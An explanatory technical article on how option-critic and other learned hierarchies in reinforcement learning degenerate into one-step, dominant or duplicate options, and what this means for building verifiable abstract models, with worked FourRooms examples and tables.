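# Degenerate and uninterpretable options in learned hierarchies, and what they mean for safety verification

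## Options, skills and what a safety proof needs from them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent has multi-step behaviours ("go to the doorway") as well as single actions ("move one cell left"), and it learns or plans with those behaviours. A programmer can write them by hand, or the agent can discover them from experience. In the most common formalism, they are called options.

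Discovered options often have one of two faults. The first is degeneracy, the loss of useful hierarchy, which occurs when options last a single step, when one option does the whole task and leaves the upper layer nothing to decide, or when several options are copies of one another. The second is semantic opacity, which occurs when an option runs for many steps, and may earn plenty of reward, but nobody can give a stable description of what it does.

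Both faults become serious when someone wants to prove that the agent is safe. Large systems are hard to check directly, so engineers check a smaller abstract model and carry the result back to the real system. A hierarchy looks like such a model because it has few decisions and a name for each. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) list interpretability among the possible benefits of hierarchy, since an observer can understand "reach the stairs" more easily than the forces at a robot's joints. They also acknowledge that only some methods produce such readable behaviour. It is an open question whether a learned hierarchy can replace a hand-designed one in a safety proof.

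### The options framework

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and rewards $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option on a Markov decision process as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta\rangle$. The initiation set $I \subseteq S$ contains the states in which the option may start. The intra-option policy $\pi$ selects primitive actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends on arrival in state $s$. For an option that opens a door, $I$ contains only states with a door in them, $\pi$ selects the actions for reaching for the knob, grasping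 it and turning it, and $\beta$ becomes 1 once the door is open.

A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option with $\beta = 1$ everywhere. This simplifies the theory because one set of equations covers both kinds of choice. It also means that an option that training has shortened to a single step still satisfies the definition, and no theorem about options can be used to identify it as a problem.

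A policy over options, written $\mu$, picks an available option, which runs until $\beta$ ends it, and then $\mu$ picks again. This is called call-and-return execution, by analogy with a subroutine in a program. The time between $\mu$'s choices can vary, so the process at the level of those choices is a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues stated this as a theorem that holds for an MDP with any fixed set of options, each run to termination.

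Planning in this coarser process requires a model of each option. Let $p(s',k \mid s,o)$ be the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. The option transition model is then

$$p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, p(s',k \mid s,o),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later outcomes count for less. A companion formula gives the expected discounted reward along the way.

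This model has two defects for a safety argument. The first is that discounting mixes the probability of arrival with the time it takes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that is certain to reach its doorway in six steps gets the entry $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, but an option that only might arrive, after one step, can get the same entry. A verifier has to set $\gamma = 1$, which turns the entries into ordinary probabilities of ending in each state. The second, worse defect is that the model covers where the option ends but not the states it passes through, so an option that crosses a forbidden cell on every run can have exactly the same transition model as one that avoids it.

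The execution rule also limits what a safety proof covers. Sutton and colleagues went on to let the agent abandon an option midway whenever another choice is worth more, and they proved that this improves the policy. But an interrupted option can end anywhere along its path, including in states missing from an abstract model built for call-and-return execution. A proof on that model therefore covers only an agent that runs its options to termination.

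### Skills

Much of the recent literature uses the term "skills" instead of "options". As Klissarov and colleagues note, researchers have mostly used the word informally for any temporally extended behaviour, and some now use it for the code that selects the behaviour. Typically, a single neural network $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ implements all the skills, where $z$ is a code drawn from a short list or from a continuous space. The agent holds $z$ fixed for a set number of steps $H$, then draws or chooses another. Researchers usually train the network without a task reward.

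A skill of this kind can be rewritten as an option whose initiation set is the whole state space and which terminates after $H$ steps. The option is not Markov, because its termination depends on elapsed time and not on the state. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a constant termination probability of $1/H$ per step restores the Markov property with the same expected duration.

Treating a fixed-length skill as an option is formally harmless, but it hides where the skill can end, which matters for a safety proof. A doorway option ends at a particular place, whereas a fixed-length skill ends after $H$ steps, in any state the agent can reach in that time from where it started. Whoever builds an abstract model must afterwards work out this set of end states for each code and each starting region before the model can have any transitions.

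### Checking a property on a smaller model

Take the property "never enter the unsafe region". To make it precise one needs a labelling function $L$, which maps each state to the facts that appear in the specification; here $L(s)$ contains "unsafe" for some states and not for others. In a world with chance in it, the practical question is how probable a violation can get. Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik (2024), in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the worst-case probability of reaching an error state as the fundamental task of the field:

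$$P_{\max} = \max_{\mu}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mu}\big(\text{some visited state } s_i \text{ has unsafe} \in L(s_i)\big).$$

Programs called model checkers compute this number. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) names Storm, Prism and Modest as the state of the art. Most methods guess a value for every state, then repeatedly update the values using the transition probabilities until they converge.

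The maximum over $\mu$ is useful for learned agents because it covers even upper-level policies that nobody has trained yet. If $P_{\max}$ is below one per cent, the probability is below one per cent under every policy over the modelled choices. The guarantee covers only those choices, so a proof for a model with only eight options doesn't apply to an agent that can also take primitive actions.

The obstacle is the number of states. Szekeres and colleagues describe state explosion, in which the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables or components. Twenty doors that can each be open or shut give 1,048,576 combinations, not counting the agent's position. The specification can multiply the count again. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026), a small four-room grid has 36 cells, but the task is not Markovian on the grid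 alone, so it needs a product model with 36 × 4 = 144 states.

Options can make verification easier by replacing many primitive steps with fewer, longer ones. A model that has states only where options start and end can be far smaller than the full one. It also needs fewer transitions to cover the same stretch of time, which matters because errors in the transition probabilities add up with each transition. Suppose that every modelled distribution over next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Then the probability of a violation within $n$ decisions is off by at most $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.3 for three hundred primitive steps, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.01 for ten option calls. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of options, because the end point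 of a long behaviour is harder to estimate than the result of one step.

Applying the abstract model's result to the real system requires care. Szekeres and colleagues call an abstraction conservative when the probability of reaching an error state is at least as high in the abstract model as in the real system. If a conservative model gives a probability of at most 0.5 per cent, the real probability is also at most 0.5 per cent. A high probability in the model doesn't show that the real system is unsafe, because it may result from the model's coarseness.

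Junges and Spaan show how a hierarchy can produce such bounds. They split a large MDP into sub-models, each with a single entry state, and build a macro-level MDP in which each state stands for one call of a sub-model. They use an interval for any sub-model they have not yet fully analysed. In their running example, a program that repeatedly sends a token over an unreliable channel, the expected time is about 12.3. The first, crude intervals give a range from 7.68 to 18.75, and dividing the channel qualities into two groups narrows it to between 10.12 and 14.25. The method requires an explicit MDP for the inside of each subroutine, which is usually missing when the subroutine is a neural network acting in a world whose transition probabilities nobody has written down.

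Each abstract state must also contain only states with the same label. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) has a small example in which this holds by construction. Its eleven states are labelled a, b or c, and the states with each label form one abstract state. The property is that the process avoids c for $k$ steps, with $k$ from 1 to 20. Because no abstract state mixes c with another label, it is always clear whether the property has failed. A partition based on something else, such as where learned options stop, doesn't guarantee this.

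### Are options the states?

An option is an action, so the phrase "options as states" is a category mistake if taken literally. People who hope to verify a hierarchy sometimes use it, though, and it can refer to two sensible ideas.

One is that the abstract state records which option is now running. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, the paper that introduced option-critic, a method that trains options on reward alone, treat the pair of state $s$ and running option $\omega$ as an augmented state. It moves according to

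$$P(s',\omega' \mid s,\omega) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[(1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,\mathbf{1}_{\omega'=\omega} + \beta_\omega(s')\,\mu(\omega' \mid s')\Big].$$

In this formula, the running option picks an action, the environment moves to $s'$, and the option then either continues or is replaced by a new one. The formula is exact, but it makes the model larger than the original MDP. Shrinking the model would require dropping $s$ and keeping only $\omega$, which is accurate only if an option's outcome hardly depends on the state where it started.

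The other idea is to treat the regions where options start and end as the abstract states, and the options as transitions between them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (2022) does this for a grid of rooms. A hand-written function maps the agent's coordinates to propositions. The four rooms form eight pairs with their adjacent corridors, and each pair has one option for each direction, making 16 options in total. Of the two ideas, this is the one that can make a verification problem smaller.

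### A worked example in FourRooms

FourRooms, the standard small test for options, has four rooms arranged in a square and joined in a ring by four one-cell doorways. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes a version on a 13-by-13 grid with 104 free cells. Four of these are doorways, so 100 are inside the rooms. We call the doorways north, east, south and west, and name each room after the two doorways it connects to, so the northwest room lies between the north and west doorways.

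The dynamics and options here follow Sutton and colleagues. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent goes in one of the other three directions, with probability 1/9 each. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each room has two hand-written options, one for each of its doorways, for a total of eight. An option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy takes a shortest path to the target doorway while minimising the chance of entering the other one. The option ends once the agent is in either doorway or anywhere else outside the room.

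If moves never failed, the abstract model would have only four states, one for each doorway. From each doorway the agent could cross either adjoining room to that room's other doorway. From the north doorway, for example, it could cross the northwest room to the west doorway or the northeast room to the east one. The model would therefore have eight transitions, all certain.

Slipping can end an option before it reaches its target doorway. Suppose the agent is in the north doorway and calls the option that crosses the northwest room to the west doorway. Its first move enters the room with probability 2/3. With probability 2/9 it bumps into the wall above or below and stays in the doorway, where the option ends at once. With probability 1/9 it slips back into the northeast room, where the option also ends because the agent is outside the option's room. From the first cell inside the northwest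 room, there is another 1/9 chance of slipping straight back out. A single call therefore reaches the west doorway with probability at most 2/3 × 8/9 = 16/27, or about 59 per cent.

A carefully hand-written option with an obvious name misses its named target at least two times in five when it starts from a doorway. The agent can easily recover by calling the option again, but a model built on the assumption that the option always reaches its target would greatly overestimate its success rate.

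The slips also add states to the list. An option that starts in a doorway can end in the cell on the far side of it, and there are eight such cells, one on each side of each doorway. The room's two options lead from these cells only to the room's two doorways, so no further states are added and the total is twelve. If the agent starts in the middle of a room, its starting cell is a thirteenth state.

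| Model of FourRooms | States | State-choice pairs | Transitions with non-zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every cell, four actions | 104 | 416 | at most 1,664 |
| Doorways only, no slipping | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Doorways and the cells beside them, with slipping | 12 | 24 | 56 |

For comparison, the model that pairs each cell with the running option has 208 states, because two options can be running in any given cell. It would have 832 if all eight could run everywhere. A coarser model uses the four rooms and four doorways as its eight regions. Its transition probabilities are intervals, because an option's chance of success depends on where in the region it starts. For example, the option to the west doorway succeeds with probability at most 8/9 from the cell beside the north doorway and almost surely from the cell beside the west doorway.

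Getting this saving requires first computing the 56 probabilities, which means solving a small problem over all the cells of each room. That work is worthwhile when the same options serve many tasks, when many rooms are alike, or when taking the product with other variables would make the flat model unmanageably large. For a single question about one 104-cell grid, the flat model is less work.

Now suppose one cell in the middle of the northwest room is unsafe. No option ends there, so none of the twelve states is labelled unsafe, and a model checker will report zero probability of entering the unsafe region. That result is correct for the model but wrong for the grid, where an option can pass through the cell before it ends. The fix is to make the unsafe cell absorbing, so that any option that enters it stops there for good, and to recompute the option models with a thirteenth state for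 that outcome. Szekeres and colleagues note that making error states absorbing does not change the probability of reaching them.

The repaired model also shows that forbidding the two options that cross the northwest room could trap the agent. When the agent leaves the north doorway for the northeast room, it can slip backwards into the northwest room, where it would have no permitted option for getting out.

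### Option contracts and the requirements

What the proof used about each option can be put in one statement, an option contract. For a start set $A$, an end set $B$, a set of forbidden states $U$ and a probability $p$, the contract for option $o$ is

$$\text{for every } s \in A:\quad \Pr\nolimits_{o}\big(o \text{ ends in } B \text{ without entering } U \mid \text{start in } s\big) \ \ge\ p.$$

Contracts can be chained when the end set of one option lies inside the start set of the next. The probability that all $n$ calls meet their contracts is at least $p^n$, which is about 90 per cent for a hundred calls with $p = 0.999$. A cautious checker counts the remainder as possible violations, so a narrow end set is a poor choice. With the west doorway alone as $B$, the contract of the crossing option from the north doorway has $p \le 0.59$, which is useless for safety. If $B$ also includes the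 two other places where the option can stop, $p = 1$ as long as the room has no forbidden cell.

Hardly anyone designs options with contracts in mind. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets out three requirements for an abstraction: it should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce planning or learning time. A hierarchy could meet all three and still be useless as a verification model, because none of them concerns forbidden states.

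1. Known start and end sets. For each option someone can state where it may begin and where it can stop, and the end sets fit the start sets of the options that follow. The doorway options pass once the list includes the cells behind the doorways. An option that may start anywhere and stop anywhere passes only in the trivial sense that both sets are the whole state space, and then the abstract model is no smaller than the flat one.

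2. Bounded error in the transition probabilities. An estimate from sample runs needs a margin that holds for every state in the start set, including starts that are rare in training, and the margin has to be small enough to survive multiplication by the number of calls.

3. Safety while the option runs. The contract has to cover the states in between, as the unsafe cell in the northwest room shows. End points alone are not enough.

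4. Agreement with the labelling function. No abstract state may mix states that the specification distinguishes. If a region is partly unsafe, either someone splits it or the checker has to treat all of it as unsafe. Agreement of this kind does not by itself require that the option have a name in English; it requires that the boundaries of the abstract states line up with the boundaries of the labels.

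5. Stability under retraining. The semi-Markov theorem holds for a fixed set of options. When training continues, $\pi$ and $\beta$ change, the probabilities $p(s',k \mid s,o)$ change with them, and a proof about last week's options is no longer a proof about the agent. Either the options stay frozen after verification, or the contracts are loose enough to hold through every permitted update, or someone checks them again each time.

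## Option-critic: options trained on reward alone

In Bacon and colleagues' option-critic, the designer chooses only how many options to learn. Everything else, including where each option ends, is trained to collect as much reward as possible on the current task. Most earlier methods first searched for subgoals, such as doorways, and then trained a policy to reach each one. In the worst case, learning to reach the subgoals takes as much work as solving the whole task. Option-critic avoids this work, but without subgoals only the reward determines where an option stops.

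### The architecture and its two gradients

The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Here the actor consists of the intra-option policies $\pi_\omega$, the termination functions $\beta_\omega$ and the policy over options $\mu$. The critic estimates several values, all of them expected discounted rewards. $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$ is the value of running option $\omega$ from state $s$, $V_\Omega(s)$ is the value of $s$ when $\mu$ is free to choose, and $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ while $\omega$ runs. What links them is $U(\omega,s')$, the value of arriving in $s'$ with $\omega$ still running:

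$$U(\omega,s') = \big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\,Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V_\Omega(s').$$

The option continues with probability $1-\beta_\omega(s')$; otherwise the agent uses $\mu$ to select an option again. $Q_U$ is the immediate reward for the action plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $U$ at the next state.

After every step the critic corrects its estimates, and then the parameters of the policies ($\theta$) and of the termination functions ($\vartheta$) move a little in the direction that increases the expected return $J$. Bacon and colleagues derived a formula for each direction. The intra-option policy gradient is

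$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{s,\omega} d(s,\omega)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{\omega}(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q_U(s,\omega,a),$$

where $d(s,\omega)$ is a discounted count of how often the agent is in $s$ with $\omega$ running. This update makes an action more likely when it leads to a high return for the whole agent. No option has a goal of its own, which is the main difference from subgoal methods, where each option has a separate reward for reaching its target.

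The termination gradient follows from the equation for $U$. Differentiating $U(\omega,s')$ with respect to $\beta_\omega(s')$ gives $V_\Omega(s')-Q_\Omega(s',\omega)$, the gain from choosing again instead of carrying on. Adding up these gains along the agent's path gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\vartheta}=-\sum_{s',\omega} d'(s',\omega)\,\frac{\partial \beta_{\omega}(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A_\Omega(s',\omega),\qquad A_\Omega(s',\omega)=Q_\Omega(s',\omega)-V_\Omega(s').$$

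Here $d'$ counts arrivals in $s'$ while $\omega$ is still running, and $A_\Omega$ is the advantage of the running option. A negative advantage raises the termination probability and a positive one lowers it.

Neither formula covers the initiation set. Option-critic lets every option start in every state, which Bacon and colleagues call perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. This is a larger problem for a verifier because, unless someone narrows the initiation sets afterwards, each option contract has to hold from every state, including states where the option has hardly ever run.

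### Why the termination probability only rises

If $\mu$ is greedy, it always picks the option with the highest value, so $V_\Omega(s)$ equals the largest $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$. As Liu and Jing point out, the advantage is then never positive, so the update can raise $\beta$ or leave it unchanged but never lower it.

In a state where one option is worth 0.90 and another 0.88, the first has an advantage of $0.90-0.90=0$, so its termination probability stays the same when it runs. The second has an advantage of $-0.02$, so its termination probability rises when it runs. If the agent later learns that the second option was better, its advantage becomes zero, which stops the rise but does not reverse it. Value estimates are noisy early in training and the best option differs from state to state, so over time most options rank second-best in most states at least once, and each time this happens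 they become permanently shorter.

Bacon and colleagues themselves reported that the termination gradient tends to shrink options over time. They thought this unsurprising because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. In their Atari experiments, they countered the shrinkage by adding a small margin $\xi=0.01$ to the advantage. The table shows the margin's effect in a state where the best option is worth 0.90.

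| Value of running option | Advantage | Effect on $\beta$ | Advantage + 0.01 | Effect on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | none | +0.010 | falls |
| 0.895 | −0.005 | rises | +0.005 | falls |
| 0.88 | −0.020 | rises | −0.010 | rises, half as fast |

The margin therefore stretches any option whose value is within 0.01 of the best. The option worth 0.88 still gets shorter, only more slowly.

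The right margin depends on the scale of the rewards, which is usually arbitrary. Multiplying or dividing every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the margin's effect. Dividing by ten makes the two options worth 0.090 and 0.088, a gap of 0.002, and the same margin now lengthens both. Multiplying by ten widens the gap to 0.2, and the margin hardly matters.

Exploration in the upper level weakens the result slightly. If $\mu$ picks at random one time in ten and $V_\Omega$ averages over its choices, then $V_\Omega = 0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.88=0.899$. The better option's advantage is now $+0.001$, so its termination probability can fall. The weaker option's advantage is $-0.019$, so the upward push on its termination probability is nineteen times as strong.

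### What the first agents learned

Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in FourRooms. The agent started in a random cell and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the east doorway and 0 elsewhere. Moves failed with probability 1/3, sending the agent to a random empty neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two agents that used only primitive actions, and it recovered faster than either when the goal moved.

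With four or eight options, terminations were more likely near the doorways, although the agent was never told that doorways mattered. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, saw the same pattern when they trained option-critic with four options. This is the most encouraging result for verification, because an abstract model needs the places where options stop as its states. Klissarov and colleagues cite this result as evidence that interpretability emerges naturally when options learn from the environment's reward.

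The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maps show only that termination is more likely near doorways than elsewhere. All the weights in this experiment started at zero, and the termination function was a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, so every option began with a 50 per cent chance of ending at each step. Under the greedy version of the rule, that chance can only grow, so no option could last more than two steps on average. Bacon and colleagues added a penalty for switching options in some experiments, which would change this arithmetic. Without such a penalty, an agent can cross a room under one option only if $\mu$ keeps choosing that option.

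The second test was Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of polygons by speeding it up or slowing it down. The agent lost 5 points for each push and 1 for each idle step, and gained 10,000 for reaching the target. With two, three or four options, it had a nearly optimal set after 40 episodes. In a sample run with four options, it used all four. In many successful runs, once the ball was close to the target, the same option brought it there, so someone could reasonably call that option "finish".

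In four Atari games (Asterisk, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Zaxxon), the agent learned eight options directly from the screen, with the margin set to 0.01. It beat DQN, then the standard deep-learning agent with primitive actions, in every game except Ms. Pacman. Bacon and colleagues also found that the intra-option policies quickly became deterministic, so they added a bonus for randomness.

"The Option-Critic Architecture" describes the learned behaviour as easy to interpret in one case, Seaquest with only two options. One option handled the periods when the player's submarine goes up, and the other handled those when it goes down. The first option's most frequent action was to fire while moving up, and only the second ever fired while moving down. These descriptions are clear, but they only cover which buttons each option presses. An option contract must specify the states where the option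 can stop and the states it may cross on the way, and "goes up" specifies neither. For example, a submarine that goes up may stop just below an enemy or run into one.

### Three ways to lose the hierarchy

Kamat and Precup report that option-critic can produce all three forms of degeneracy: one-step options, a single dominant option and near-duplicates. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) makes the stronger claim that option-critic eventually either uses only one option or switches frequently between options.

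The same update can produce both constant switching and total dominance by one option. If the ranking of the options changes from cell to cell, each option is second-best in many cells, so its termination probability rises there and the agent ends up switching at almost every step. If one option is best in every cell, its advantage is zero everywhere, so the update does not shorten it, while every other option ends soon after it starts.

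An option that takes an early lead tends to keep it. Kamat and Precup explain that the termination rule suppresses the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly. After that, only the best option in a given state gets further training, so the gap widens. An option worth 0.88 today might have reached 0.95 with more practice, but the agent stops practising it. Kamat and Precup trained option-critic with two options on simulated walking robots and similar tasks, counted how many steps each option was active, and found that only one stayed in use.

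Near-duplicates arise because all the options learn from the same reward. In the extreme case where every option ends after one step, $\beta=1$ and $U(\omega,s')$ reduces to $V_\Omega(s')$, which doesn't depend on $\omega$. The value $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ is then the same for every option, so the same action is best in $s$ for all of them. The options then differ only because of accidents of training, such as the premature freezing on an early action that Liu and Jing call policy necrosis.

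Changing the margin can replace one form of degeneracy with another. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) trained option-critic with four options on a simulated robot in a four-room maze. They varied the margin from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, with five runs at each value. The table shows some of their results.

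| Margin | Average option length (steps) | Shortest path to goal (steps) | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 31.4 | 91,826 |
| 0.01 | 4.96 | 32.0 | 112,610 |
| 0.05 | 8.66 | 33.8 | 239,665 |
| 0.06 | 16.80 | 37.0 | 422,089 |
| 0.08 | 45.30 | 50.4 | 500,579 |
| 0.10 | 33.39 | 41.8 | 500,336 |

Without a margin, each option is effectively a single action. With a margin of 0.08, an average option covers about 90 per cent of the path, and in one plotted run the robot never changed option. In the range between, roughly 0.01 to 0.05, a route of about thirty steps contains several options. Most of the agents that produced the long options at the top of the range had not finished learning when training stopped at about 500,000 steps, so a fully trained agent might use different options.

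The training times are less reliable. The fastest learner in the table had options of almost exactly one step, but when Johnson and Weitzenfeld forced every option to end after one step in a separate experiment, training was slower. It took 172,864 steps, compared with 118,490 with learned termination. Across their four experiments, what appears to be the same default agent on the same maze took between about 112,600 and 175,100 steps, a spread as large as the effect in question. The change in option length is more than thirtyfold and much harder to attribute to noise.

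Reward doesn't protect against degeneracy. The robot with one-step options found a route of 31.4 steps, and the one with five-step options found a route of 32.0, so an engineer who looked only at the task score would have no reason to suspect that the first robot had lost its hierarchy.

Later work tried to fix the termination rule. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) justified the margin as a cost of deliberation, and *The Termination Critic* (2019) trained termination to make an option's end point predictable instead of to increase return. Klissarov and colleagues (2025) note that someone must still choose the deliberation cost for each environment, and describe more general solutions to degeneracy as an open area of research.

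### One task gives no reason for a hierarchy

A better optimiser would not solve this, because the objective doesn't score useful options any higher. In any MDP, some policy over primitive actions is optimal, so the best return with options is no higher than the best return without them. A perfect set of doorway options therefore achieves the same return as a set of one-step options.

An obvious response is to penalize the agent for each decision, so that longer options become worthwhile. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, show that when there is only one task, the best arrangement under this penalty is a single option that solves the entire task, which the agent starts once and never leaves. Without the penalty, the length of options does not affect the objective. Options of intermediate length, such as those that cross one room, can appear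 during learning or because learning is imperfect, but the objective does not specifically reward them with or without the penalty.

Both gradients optimize only the return on the current task, so an option gets no credit for speeding up learning on later tasks. Useful structure may survive training, but the objective does not protect it. This matters because supporters of hierarchy can argue that options are meant to help with exploration and later tasks. Klissarov and colleagues argue that an agent with suitable options may give up some performance in return for learning from fewer samples. The faster recovery in FourRooms after the goal moved fits this view.

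Wan and Sutton's remedy is to train on more tasks than there are options. The agent then can't keep a separate option for each task, and the best options are the parts that several solutions share. They tested this in a FourRooms grid where moves never fail, with 20 possible goals in training, two learnable options, the four primitive actions and a penalty for each decision. One learned option travelled clockwise through the rooms and the other anticlockwise, and both stopped at room entrances. The learned options closely resembled two that Wan and Sutton had designed by hand, and in the best runs planning for 16 new goals took no more computation than with the hand-designed pair.

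This supports the diagnosis, since adding tasks produced the doorway options that an agent with a single task has no reason to keep. But the conditions were favourable, as the grid is tiny, each run took 100 million training steps, and the displayed options come from the best parameter setting. Because many training goals were in corners, the learned options also sometimes wandered along the edges of a room before leaving it. The agent kept its primitive actions, so it could still stop and choose again in any cell. This doesn't harm planning, but it makes verification harder because the model has to include every place at which the agent can make a choice.

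### What degeneracy does to the FourRooms model

The table sets degenerate options beside the hand-written doorway options.

| Options in FourRooms | Decision points | State-option pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written doorway options | 12 | 24 |
| The same options, each in two copies | 12 | 48 |
| $K$ one-step options | 104 | $104K$ (832 for $K=8$) |
| One option for the whole task | 1 starting region | 1 |

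With one-step options, every cell is a decision point and every option can start in every cell. Eight options therefore give 832 cell-option pairs, twice the 416 cell-action pairs of the flat model, which has four primitive actions. If the learned policies are deterministic, each option picks one of the four actions in a given cell, so merging identical rows reduces the count to at most 416. Each primitive step also requires its own option call, so small errors in the transition probabilities accumulate just as they do without a hierarchy.

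A verifier could instead drop the options and check the flat model. The result would cover every possible policy and so hold after any retraining, but it would be useless for a property such as "never enter the unsafe cell". If the cell is reachable, some possible policy leads to it, so the worst-case probability of entering it is 1. To get a better bound, the verifier has to put the learned policies back into the model, and that bound no longer holds once those policies change.

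An agent doesn't need to be fully degenerate for the model to become this large. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so every option-critic option has some chance of ending in every cell it passes through. Even if that chance is 2 per cent per step, an option that needs ten steps to cross a room stops early about 18 per cent of the time. All 104 cells are again decision points, and a single option call can end in any of them. With eight options the model could have up to $104\times104\times8=86,528$ transitions, compared with at most 1,664 in the flat model. Engineers could avoid this by fixing a cut-off, such as ending an option only where $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, but that would change the trained agent, so they would have to check that it still performs the task.

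When a single option dominates, the model has only one starting region, one option and one transition to the goal. The transition may even have probability 1, because an agent that keeps trying will eventually arrive. The model omits every cell in between, including any unsafe one. The option's contract would therefore have to state that the agent reaches the goal from every starting cell without entering the unsafe cell, which is the original safety question. Answering it means analysing the agent's behaviour cell by cell. This is easy in a small grid, but in a large state space it is the work that the hierarchy was supposed to divide up.

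The options that the agent no longer uses are also a problem. They count as much as the dominant option in a worst-case check, and they have had the least training. In their Atari tests, Bacon and colleagues let the policy over options pick at random 5 per cent of the time, which is enough to start a neglected option occasionally. An engineer who wants a proof about the dominant option has to delete the others from the agent first.

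Duplicates add less work to verification. Two copies of each doorway option double the pairs from 24 to 48 and add no information, but the verifier can merge exact copies. Near-copies are harder because the verifier has to bound how much they differ in every state. A comparison based on ordinary runs mostly covers the states the agent often visits, so two options that agree in 103 cells and differ only in the one beside the unsafe cell would look identical.

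## A 2026 test of what extra options contribute

Option-critic agents with eight options reach the FourRooms goal sooner than agents with one or two, although adding options should help little if they shrink towards single steps. In a preprint of September 2026, Liu and Jing argue that each option is wrong in about half of the grid, and that extra options help because the options are seldom all wrong in the same cell, not because any behaviour lasts several steps.

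The 2026 paper treats the gain from extra options as the main result of the original paper, which is a little unfair to Bacon and colleagues, who designed their FourRooms experiment to test recovery after the goal moved. But asking what extra options contribute is still useful, because a curve of performance against the number of options, $K$, combines the effects of three changes. A larger $K$ gives the agent more ways to divide its behaviour over time, more separate policies to train, and more decisions for the upper level.

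### The design

Liu and Jing kept the grid and goal of the original experiment and used five transition settings. In one, moves never fail. In two, the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2, and in the other two it teleports to a random free cell with the same probabilities. They also used two rewards. The sparse reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, as in the original work, and the constant cost is −1 for every step. Numbers from the two rewards can't be compared directly.

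They then separately varied $K$ (1, 2, 4 or 8), termination (learned, or forced after every step by setting $\beta=1$ everywhere), and lower-level exploration (the chance that the agent takes a random primitive action instead of the one its option picks), which the original algorithm does not have. They kept all other settings at the values in the original work.

After 1,000 training episodes they froze each agent and calculated its performance exactly. If $T$ is the step at which the agent reaches the goal, and runs stop after 1,000 steps, the expected length is

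$$\mathbb{E}[\min(T,1000)]=\sum_{t=0}^{999}\Pr(T>t).$$

The transition probabilities and the frozen policies determine every term, so the evaluation has no sampling error. This method is close to what a model checker does, and it is possible because the world has only 104 cells. During evaluation, lower-level exploration was off, even for agents trained with it, but the upper level still chose at random one time in ten. Each condition had 350 training runs, with random seeds matched across conditions.

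### Forcing every option to end after one step

The termination update described in the last section drifts towards a rule that lets an option continue only if it is worth strictly more than choosing again. Liu and Jing prove that no option can meet this condition when the upper level and the termination test use the same values. The running option's advantage is then never positive, so every option ends at every step and the agent behaves exactly as it would with $\beta=1$. Letting the best option continue would not change the agent's behaviour, since the agent would choose that option again anyway.

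The two sets of values can differ when the upper level explores, and then the rule can do harm. Liu and Jing construct a world with one state and two options, each with two actions. Whichever action the agent takes, option G gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while option B always gives 1/2. The agent tries each action once, starting with G's. With probability 1/16, both tries of G give 0, so G's estimated value is 0 and B's is 1/2. The upper level adds a bonus to the estimate of any choice it has rarely tried, so it would eventually select G. But the termination test compares the estimates without the bonus. B's estimate is higher, so B keeps running, and the agent never collects the samples that would correct its estimate of G.

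After such a start, the agent loses 1/4 per step on average. Its regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, is therefore at least $(T-2)/64$ after $T$ steps. With forced termination, the upper level's choice always takes effect, and the regret is at most about $64\ln T+2$. After a million steps, the regret is at least about 15,600 without forced termination and at most about 890 with it.

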